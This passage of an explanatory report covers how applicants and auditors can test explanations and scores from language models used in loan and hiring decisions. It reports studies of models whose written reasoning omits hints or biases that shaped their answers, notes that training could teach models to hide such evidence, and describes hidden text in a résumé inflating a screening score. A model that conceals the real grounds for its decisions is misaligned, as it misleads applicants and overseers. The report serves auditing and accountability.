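The larger Llama model did better on all six of the study's data sets, while the results for Mistral and Gemma were mixed. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to succeed more often, but their figures do not support this as a general rule.

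*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer trend across ten Llama and Qwen models, which judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of counterfactuals that reversed the model's answer. On the film reviews, the share rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest.

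Film reviews are an easy case, though, because almost any reader would judge a review differently if "dull" became "engaging". A model can therefore succeed without knowing anything particular about itself. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how close each edit was to the original text, because nobody can check every possible review to find the smallest edit that would work. Their results therefore do not conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that there was no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at finding small changes that worked.

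Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to list the words behind its answer and then edit only those words. For one Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, this brought the edits to film reviews closer to the passages that people considered important, but the share of edits that reversed the model's answer fell from 92% to 82%. The effect varied between models, but it is a warning to lenders that judge explanations by how sensible they look.

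The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better. A lender can find out by running the same test on the model it uses.

### Using an explanation to predict other decisions

A model may describe its general criteria well even if it cannot identify the exact point where its decision would change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Most tasks used descriptions of real people, such as patients who might have heart disease or employees who might leave their jobs.

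Another model, the predictor, saw the first model's decision about one person and guessed its decision about a similar person, who differed in at most two features. It guessed once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation had delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

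If a predictor was right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain would be 30%, because it improved by 9 of the 30 percentage points it could have gained. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model that wrote the explanations. They were highest for predicting diabetes, at 43% on average, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%. The conclusion was the same when predictors read the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users.

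Much of this benefit does not depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had reached the same decision, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so the other model's explanation gave almost nine-tenths of the benefit. A model's explanation does seem to contain some information about its decision that another model's lacks, but most of its usefulness comes from general good sense about the task.

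Some explanations were worse than none. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, which the stated principle cannot explain.

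### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can look like a record of how the model reached its decision, and a lender could store it and present it in a dispute. Researchers test whether the text is complete by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model then switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete record would include it.

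*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models trained to reason still seem to disclose more than others. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 probably differ because the studies used different hints and ways of counting.

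Young tested 12 models with freely available weights, including DeepSeek-R1, on 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints they had used between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but final answers are also much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final answer may miss an influence that the lender's stored reasoning would reveal, so she has good reason to ask for both.

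These hints were artificial, and a lender would not normally put the right answer in an application. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that a model's reasoning did not mention in hiring, university admissions and loan decisions. They used a language model to suggest features that might matter and to write pairs of applications that differed in one of them. They used a test like the sign test described earlier to compare the paired decisions. A feature counted as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decisions differed.

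In one pair of loan applications, the finances were identical but a single sentence about the applicant's religion differed, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other. In its reasoning for the refusal, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. In its reasoning for the approval, it gave the same ratio but found that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. It did not cite religion in either case. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the pairs with different decisions.

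Other models favoured loan applicants who seemed fluent in English or wrote formally, by 2 to 5 percentage points. These influences may be hard to guess. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that an unmentioned influence is not always unfair, and that some pairs may have differed in more than the intended feature. The effects were also small, so they would change few decisions. But someone who read only the reasoning for the refused loan would have seen an ordinary concern about debt.

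Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. Young reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to use hints more often, the models mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues note in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that researchers widely consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their written reasoning, because this could encourage them to deceive. For example, a vendor that trained its hiring model never to mention age in its reasoning might remove the evidence of age discrimination without stopping the discrimination.

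### When models report their weights accurately

Models can sometimes describe fairly accurately how they weigh different features. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary people, including a Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each person had random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights.

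The researchers used 5,000 new choices to work out the weights the models had learned, then asked the models to state those weights. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match between stated and actual weights, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Weights that the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
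| Weights the models already had for other choices | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models could not have used common sense to guess the weights, because the weights were random. Versions not trained on the choices produced reports that correlated with the weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Training on accurate reports also improved the models' accounts of weights the researchers had not taught them, which suggests that the models learned more than a list of answers. The best results came close to the highest correlation researchers have observed in people, about 0.80.

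A correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variation in the actual weights unexplained, so an applicant could receive a broadly accurate list in which the weight for her debts was badly wrong. The experiment also used choices with five numerical features, which are much simpler to judge than bank statements and a covering letter.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to describe those choices correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the experiment ruled out guessing from the question, but they argue that no study has shown models monitoring their own internal states. When they repeated another well-known test, in which models predict labels derived from their own internal activity, simple classifiers given only the input performed just as well.

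An applicant may not care whether a report comes from introspection or a stored description, as long as it is accurate. But a stored description covers how the model usually decides, so it may miss an odd phrase in her letter that affected only her rating.

An auditor with access to a model's internal workings may eventually be able to tell which reports to trust. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that prolonged training on choices alone could lead to accurate reports. In models that reported accurately, the internal calculations for making a choice and for describing it were more alike. The researchers could measure this similarity without interpreting the reports. So far they have shown this link only in a restricted setting, and an applicant could not run the check herself.

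### What an applicant can infer, and how to confirm it

For now, the applicant can use the model's explanation to decide what to test.

| What the explanation contains | What she may infer | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "Your debt payments were too high" | Debt is a good candidate for testing | A higher rating when only the debt payments fall substantially |
| "You would have been approved at 20%" | A lower figure might help, but 20% may be too low or not low enough | Approval at exactly 20%, then tests of values between 20% and 30% |
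| A debt she has already repaid | Her file may be wrong, or the model may have invented the debt | A check of the file, then a new decision on the correct figures |
| No mention of her age | Almost nothing | Many pairs of applications that differ only in age |

The lender or an independent auditor would have to run these tests on the same version of the model, with the same instructions and documents. If the applicant pasted her refusal letter into a public chatbot, she would get an explanation from a system that had not made the decision. Each test needs a new conversation that leaves out the earlier decision and explanation. The lender or auditor should also repeat each test several times, because answers and explanations can vary between runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

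Suppose her rating rises from 35 to 62 when her debt payments fall from 30% to 20% of her income, and the lender's cut-off is 60. If repeated runs give similar results, she has good evidence that debt mattered and that this reduction would have been enough to meet the cut-off. Other factors may also have influenced the rating. To test whether her covering letter lowered it, the lender could restore the original debt figure and replace the letter with a neutral one.

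Confirming that a feature had no influence is much harder. An effect as large as the one Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion would produce only about two extra approvals in 50 pairs of applications, too few for the sign test to detect reliably. An applicant who suspects discrimination therefore needs a regulator or auditor to test hundreds or thousands of pairs. If an explanation cites her age, she can use it to request that test. If the explanation doesn't mention age, the lender cannot use that omission to show that age played no part.

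## How to test and validate a general-purpose model used for decisions

An auditor can test a general-purpose model on thousands of made-up applications without deceiving an employer or a lender. The results are harder to interpret than those from a points formula because the model may score the same application differently each time. To reproduce a real decision, the auditor also needs the instructions the organisation gave the model, the version of the model it used, and an account of what staff did with the score.

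### Whether the model decides or advises

Castleman, Shen and colleagues suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies use general-purpose models for hiring without adapting them to the task (*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). Business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to find, but a few cases are public. Privacy International found that the recruitment platform Talenteria uses ChatGPT for initial screening. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because a large European marketplace for freelancers was already using it (*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, 2025). The Los Angeles chatbot described earlier is used for benefits, but only to advise caseworkers.

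Hiring software is harder to classify. According to *How Applicant Tracking Systems Work*, a guide from the job-search company Huntr, none of the systems it examined rejects applicants on its own. But Oregon State University's *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025) points out that an applicant whom the software ranks too low for anyone to read has in effect been rejected. If 500 people apply and recruiters read only the top 50 applications, the software hasn't formally rejected anyone, but its ranking determines the outcome for the other 450. An applicant should therefore ask how far down the list the recruiters read. Someone refused by a lender or a health insurer could ask how often its staff depart from the model's recommendation, since people tend to follow AI advice.

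An auditor who tests only the model will miss the process around it. In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) assessed a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation by mapping both the vendor's system and the employer's procedure. For each step, they recorded what information went in, who or what processed it, and what came out. They warn that a model can pass a fairness test while the process around it remains unfair.

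### Repeated scores for one application

In June 2026, the recruitment technology company HackerRank published the code of a tool that scores résumés with a language model. Sullivan reports in *The HackerRank Open-Source ATS Didn't Have a Bug* that the blogger Dan Kinsky ran it 100 times on the same résumé and got scores from 66 to 99. An employer with a cut-off of 85 would have rejected that résumé 65% of the time. When Kinsky tried a stronger model, the scores varied less, but the résumé fell below a cut-off of 60 in 28% of runs.

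Pinggy's *HackerRank Open-Sourced Its ATS* (2026) gives six more scores (27, 34, 32, 34, 34 and 30), which it attributes to the issue tracker in the tool's code repository. Their standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 2.9 points. Whoever ran this test had lowered the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are.

Small differences can grow at several steps in the tool's process. The documentation, interviewstreet's *Hiring Agent*, describes how a language model extracts each section of the résumé, picks seven of the applicant's coding projects, and then scores everything. The example model in the setup instructions, gemma3:4b, is very small. Some categories in Kinsky's results also varied more than others. The score for technical skills, which is close to a checklist, was 8 out of 10 in 98 of the 100 runs, while the score for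 projects, which requires more judgement, varied widely.

Sullivan, who works for a company that sells skills assessments, concludes that the overall score has no reliability. Repeated scores for one résumé cannot establish this, because reliability compares random variation with the real differences between candidates. Suppose candidates' average scores have a standard deviation of 15, and repeated scores for each candidate have a standard deviation of 8. Real differences then account for 15² / (15² + 8²) = 78% of the variation, which many testers would accept. But a candidate whose average is close to the cut-off would still pass or fail largely by chance.

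Other systems vary much less. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), nine models scored each job application four times. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model marked 435 geometry exams four times, using 28 yes-or-no criteria.

| Test | Scale | Variation between runs |
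|---|---|---|
| HackerRank's tool, one résumé, 100 runs | Total score | From 66 to 99 |
| HackerRank's tool, six logged scores | Total score | Standard deviation of 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, job applications | 1 to 10 | Average standard deviation of 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, job applications | 1 to 10 | Average standard deviation of 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, freelancer profiles | 10 points | 2.5% of cases varied, by at most 1 point |
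| Geometry exams | 40 points | Same total in 67.5% of pairs of runs |

The choice of model matters, because scores from DeepSeek V3.2 varied about ten times as much as those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same applications. Breaking a judgement into yes-or-no questions may also make scores more consistent, as the exam results and HackerRank's technical skills score suggest. But neither study compared that approach with an overall judgement by the same model on the same task. Even in the exam test, 22.8% of pairs of runs differed by more than one mark, enough to change the result for a student near the pass mark.

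### How many runs a test needs

Kinsky's résumé passed 35% of the time at a cut-off of 85. A rejected applicant with the same pass rate who changes her graduation year and tries again has a 35% chance of passing even if the year makes no difference.

The solution is to run each version many times and compare the averages. If each version gets n runs and the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ points at the usual 0.05 significance level, the tester needs δ to be about 2.8 standard errors. That gives

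n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

If the standard deviation is 3, close to that of the six logged scores, detecting a 2-point effect takes 36 runs of each version (16 × 9 / 4), or 72 in total. The table shows the number of runs per version for other cases. A standard deviation of 8 is a rough estimate for Kinsky's 100 runs, based on their range.

| Standard deviation | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
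|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 144 | 36 | 6 |
| 5 | 400 | 100 | 16 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 256 | 41 |

A tester has to estimate the standard deviation of the scores first, and six runs are too few to do it well. If six scores give an estimate of 2.9, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 7, so the test might need as few as 13 runs of each version or almost 200. If the organisation reports only whether an application passed, the tester needs about 100 runs of each version to detect a rise in the pass rate from 35% to 55%.

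Repeated runs of one résumé also show only how the model treats that résumé. To test whether the model generally penalises older applicants, an auditor should use most of the runs on different résumés, sending each in two versions that differ only in age. Random variation averages out across the pairs, and no single odd résumé determines the result. The sign test described earlier still works here.

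An employer could make each decision less arbitrary by averaging scores from several runs, as Sullivan recommends. Averaging nine runs reduces a standard deviation of 8 to about 2.7. An applicant rejected after a single run could reasonably ask for this, because an average above the cut-off would show that her rejection was a matter of luck, without her having to show that the model is biased or that her file contains errors.

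### Wording and hidden text

A tester has only three things to change in a loan formula with three features, but a résumé or covering letter can be reworded in endless ways, some of which affect the score. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested small open models by changing a résumé's presentation but not the competence it described. It found that models with more valid scores were not necessarily steadier when the wording changed. Larger models may be less sensitive to such changes.

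Pagan and colleagues measured the effect of style with larger models. Eleven models each wrote covering letters for the same 500 candidates, and nine of those models then scored the applications. When the scorers saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.45 points above the norm on the 10-point scale, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, averaged 0.53 below it. When the scorers also saw the CVs, the best writing model's advantage fell to 0.12 points. In the worst combination of writing models, about 2 in 25 well-qualified candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letters.

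These results complicate paired tests. If a tester asks a chatbot for a second version of a letter with a different graduation year, the chatbot may also change the style, which could raise or lower the score. Editing the year by hand is safer. An applicant might also get a better score by switching writing tools, without being any better at the job.

The text the model receives may differ from what the applicant sees in her résumé. HackerRank's tool converts a PDF to text before scoring it, and Pinggy describes a report of someone hiding text in a résumé by matching it to the background colour. The hidden text claimed internships at Google and Meta, and the score rose from below zero to 91. The conversion could also lose one of an honest applicant's jobs. The tool can save the extracted data, so an employer that uses it could show her what the model received. She should ask for that version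 as well as her original file.

### Hidden instructions and changing versions

An applicant can often query the same public model as the employer, as many times as she can afford, but she usually doesn't have the employer's instructions. In HackerRank's tool, for example, open-source contributions and personal projects make up 65% of the score. An engineer couldn't discover that rule by asking a chatbot to rate her résumé. She can find it only because HackerRank published the code.

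The exact wording of the instructions matters more or less depending on what the tester wants to know. Castleman and colleagues tested whether models could identify the better-qualified of two candidates and got similar results with three variations of their prompts. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that Gemini relied more on skills and on social and demographic characteristics when asked to compare freelancers side by side than when asked to score them one at a time. An applicant who asks a public model for a score may therefore miss discrimination that appears only when the employer asks for a ranking.

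Different versions of a model can also disagree. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, disagreed on the final judgement for 39% of résumés. GPT-5.1 gave the highest average scores. An employer that switched between these models without changing its cut-off score could change how many applicants pass, as well as which ones.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested 13 versions of the models behind eight public AI services. On a 100-point scale, Google's slower Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate's résumé nearly 30 points lower than its faster one did. Webster also submitted the résumés in three successive rounds and found significant shifts in 13 of 39 combinations of model and job, when chance alone would produce about two. The largest was a 9.1-point drop. Webster did not establish what caused these shifts, but they are a good reason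 to alternate original and altered applications during a test. If a tester sends all the originals on Monday and all the altered copies on Friday, a change in the service could look like an effect of the alteration.

Research goes out of date quickly for the same reason. None of the nine models that scored applications for Pagan and colleagues in 2026 was among the 13 versions Webster tested in 2025. An organisation that rents a model from its developer may also be unable to rerun an old decision once the developer withdraws the version that made it. So when the organisation makes a decision, it should save the instructions, the version name, the exact text the model received and several repeated scores.

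### Recovering the model's criteria

An auditor can work out a language model's criteria without relying on the model's explanation of them. Hoffmann and colleagues created 10,800 freelancer profiles covering every combination of characteristics such as experience, skills and daily rate. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score each of the 172,800 pairs three times. Because the characteristics varied independently, differences in the average scores show the effect of each.

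The table gives the largest effect of each characteristic, compared with a strong candidate who matches the project in every respect.

| Difference from the strong candidate | Largest effect on a 10-point score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| Weaker reputation on the platform | −1.19 |
| Different technical skills | −0.69 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work when the client wants someone on site | −0.50 |
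| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 |

A weighted sum of these characteristics explained 90% of the variation in scores. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the sum was typically within about 0.4 points of the model's score. In this setting, Gemini behaved much like the points formula in the loan example. A company that ran the same experiment on its own model could calculate how many points each characteristic took off an applicant's score and use the results to prepare reasons for a refusal.

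Gemini lowered scores for daily rates below the client's budget as well as for high ones, and sometimes treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience. A freelancer who cut her rate because she was struggling to find work could therefore unexpectedly lower her score. Completing a first project would help her more, since freelancers with no history on the platform lost about 1.2 points, while those with one completed project lost 0.56.

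The averages for names hide small differences in how the model treated groups. For example, when the freelancer had an Arabic name, it penalised a lack of reputation by 0.07 points more and a lack of experience by 0.07 points less. Effects this small would change a decision only for someone very close to a cut-off.

The experiment could detect only the effects of characteristics that the researchers chose to vary. It also used tidy profiles with clearly separated facts, and a real CV or covering letter might produce a less regular pattern. The method took more than 500,000 scores, so it suits a regulator or a company better than an applicant. But it produced about six times as many observations as the 83,000 made-up job applications described earlier, and no recruiter had to read the profiles.

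### Searching for recourse with a language model

Language models can also search for changes that would reverse a decision. In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, Tabei (2026) asked the language model GLM-5.3 to suggest changes to a refused person's file, five at a time. Separate software rejected impossible suggestions and ran the others through the decision system. It then built on the most promising ones, and the language model was shown which earlier attempts had worked. The search ended after 30 requests to the language model.

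Tabei compared this method with the DiCE program described earlier on 400 cases from four data sets. The language model could change up to three features in each suggestion and five in total.

| | Language-model search | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Different successful options per person | 75.2 | 21.0 |
| People with at least one option | 395 of 400 | 398 of 400 |
| Average number of features changed | 4.2 | 2.0 |
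| Runs of the decision system per person | 127 | 10,000 |
| Time per person | 232 seconds | 1 second |

Few people need 75 options, and DiCE's options were usually simpler. When Tabei limited each suggestion to one change, the language model's options needed 2.8 changes on average, but it produced only 52.5 per person. The method's more useful advantage is that it ran the decision system far less often than DiCE did. DiCE found no options when Tabei limited it to 150 or 1,000 runs. Even 127 runs would exceed the 50 what-if queries that Stewart proposes allowing, though an organisation could run the search itself.

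The decision systems in Tabei's tests were ordinary classifiers that always gave the same file the same answer. A language model can give different answers to the same file, so some useless changes would appear to work by luck. If each useless change had a 5% chance of passing, testing 127 of them would produce about six false successes. The organisation would have to rerun the most promising changes before recommending them. If a changed file passed 20 times out of 20, the organisation could be fairly confident that its true pass rate was at least 86%.

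### Stable scores that tell candidates apart

A model's scores can be perfectly repeatable and still useless. In Kinsky's test, HackerRank's tool gave full marks for experience in every run, and according to Sullivan, it gave those same marks to both a principal engineer and an intern.

Webster found a similar problem by scoring three résumés for jobs that did not match them. The table shows the results for a human resources manager job.

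| Candidate's background | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Call centres and bank management | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

Grok 3 could easily pass a bias audit, because a model that gives almost everyone a high score treats all groups alike. Webster calls this the "illusion of neutrality". The kind of audit New York City requires therefore cannot show whether the software selects suitable people.

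Castleman and colleagues developed a stricter test of whether models recognise better candidates. They started with a résumé that met every requirement of a real job advertisement. They removed some required qualifications to create a weaker candidate, or added some preferred ones to create a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time, but many other models did worse, especially when the two résumés were similar. Models also often picked a winner between equally qualified candidates when they could have declined to choose.

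An employer can run this test on its own job advertisements before it rejects anyone. Passing is a minimum requirement, because one candidate in each pair has everything the other has and more. Recruiters have to choose between candidates with different strengths, and the test has no correct answer for those cases.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. The nine models in Pagan and colleagues' study ranked candidates' CVs very similarly, with an average correlation of 0.92. But the study defined a well-qualified candidate as one whose CV resembled the text of the job advertisement, so the models may agree simply because they all score matching words highly. Their agreement also means someone rejected by one employer's model may do badly with the next employer's, as happened with pymetrics.

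### Following what happens to people

None of these résumé studies measured how well candidates performed once hired. According to Castleman and colleagues, earlier research on accuracy compared models with human ratings or with employers' past hiring choices. A model can match both and still repeat the employers' mistakes. The résumé studies therefore provide much less support for using these models than validation studies provide for using risk instruments, even though many of those validation studies were weak.

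To test whether the scores predict performance, an employer would have to score applicants, hire some without regard to the score, and hide the scores from the managers who later assess their work. It could then calculate the AUC, the error rates at its cut-off and, if the model gives probabilities, the calibration. A lender could do the same with repayments. The test has to use the organisation's own instructions and applicants, since a model that predicts well with one set of instructions may do worse with another.

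This takes time, and the model may change before the results arrive. But an organisation that has kept its old applications can have the new version score them and compare the scores with known outcomes. For example, an employer with files on 600 people it hired, 120 of whom left within a year, could test a new model against those outcomes in a day. A new version of a questionnaire-based risk instrument is harder to test this way, because it may ask questions that nobody put to the earlier group.

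Old applications are limited evidence because, like a lender's past loans, they usually show outcomes only for the people the employer accepted. Letters written before applicants began using chatbots may also differ from current ones, so the employer should keep adding recent cases.

After each update, the employer should also check how many individual decisions change. Suppose the old and new versions each pass 400 of 1,000 applicants, but only 300 people pass both times. The pass rate is still 40%, yet 200 people get a different result. Some of those differences may be random, so the employer should run the old version twice. If 120 results differ between those two runs, the update is responsible for only part of the difference. The employer should do the same check when it changes the instructions, even if the model stays the same.

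### What carries over from earlier research

The table applies the main findings about older systems to general-purpose models. Where researchers have not tested a finding on these models, the verdict is an inference from how the models work.

| Finding about older systems | With a general-purpose model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A true reason may not tell a person what to change | Carries over | An explanation can still leave out another reason for the refusal |
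| Software can find the smallest change that reverses a decision | Weakens | Text has no fixed list of features, and a change may succeed by luck |
| Software can prove that a person has no route to approval | Fails for free text | Nobody can list every letter or CV that a person could submit |
| Advice can stop working when the model changes | Carries over, more strongly | Developers replace models often, and versions disagree |
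| Equally accurate models disagree about the same person | Carries over, more strongly | Even one model can give the same person different results |
| People guess hidden rules badly | Probably carries over | They see neither the instructions nor the effect of their wording |
| People can respond better to a published rule | Weakens | Published instructions do not fix how much weight the model gives each fact |
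| People read too much into explanations | Probably carries over | A fluent explanation still leaves out what other changes would do |
| One pair of applications can prove that a feature mattered | Fails if scores vary | The second result may differ by chance |
| A few queries can reveal a simple formula | Weakens | Researchers recovered approximate weights, but needed over 500,000 scores |
| AUC, calibration and error rates can show whether scores predict outcomes | Carries over | These measures need only scores and outcomes, though calibration also needs probabilities |
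| A tool needs testing where an organisation uses it | Carries over, more strongly | Each organisation's instructions can change the results |
| A validation study supports later use of the same tool | Weakens | It covers one version and one set of instructions, and either may soon change |
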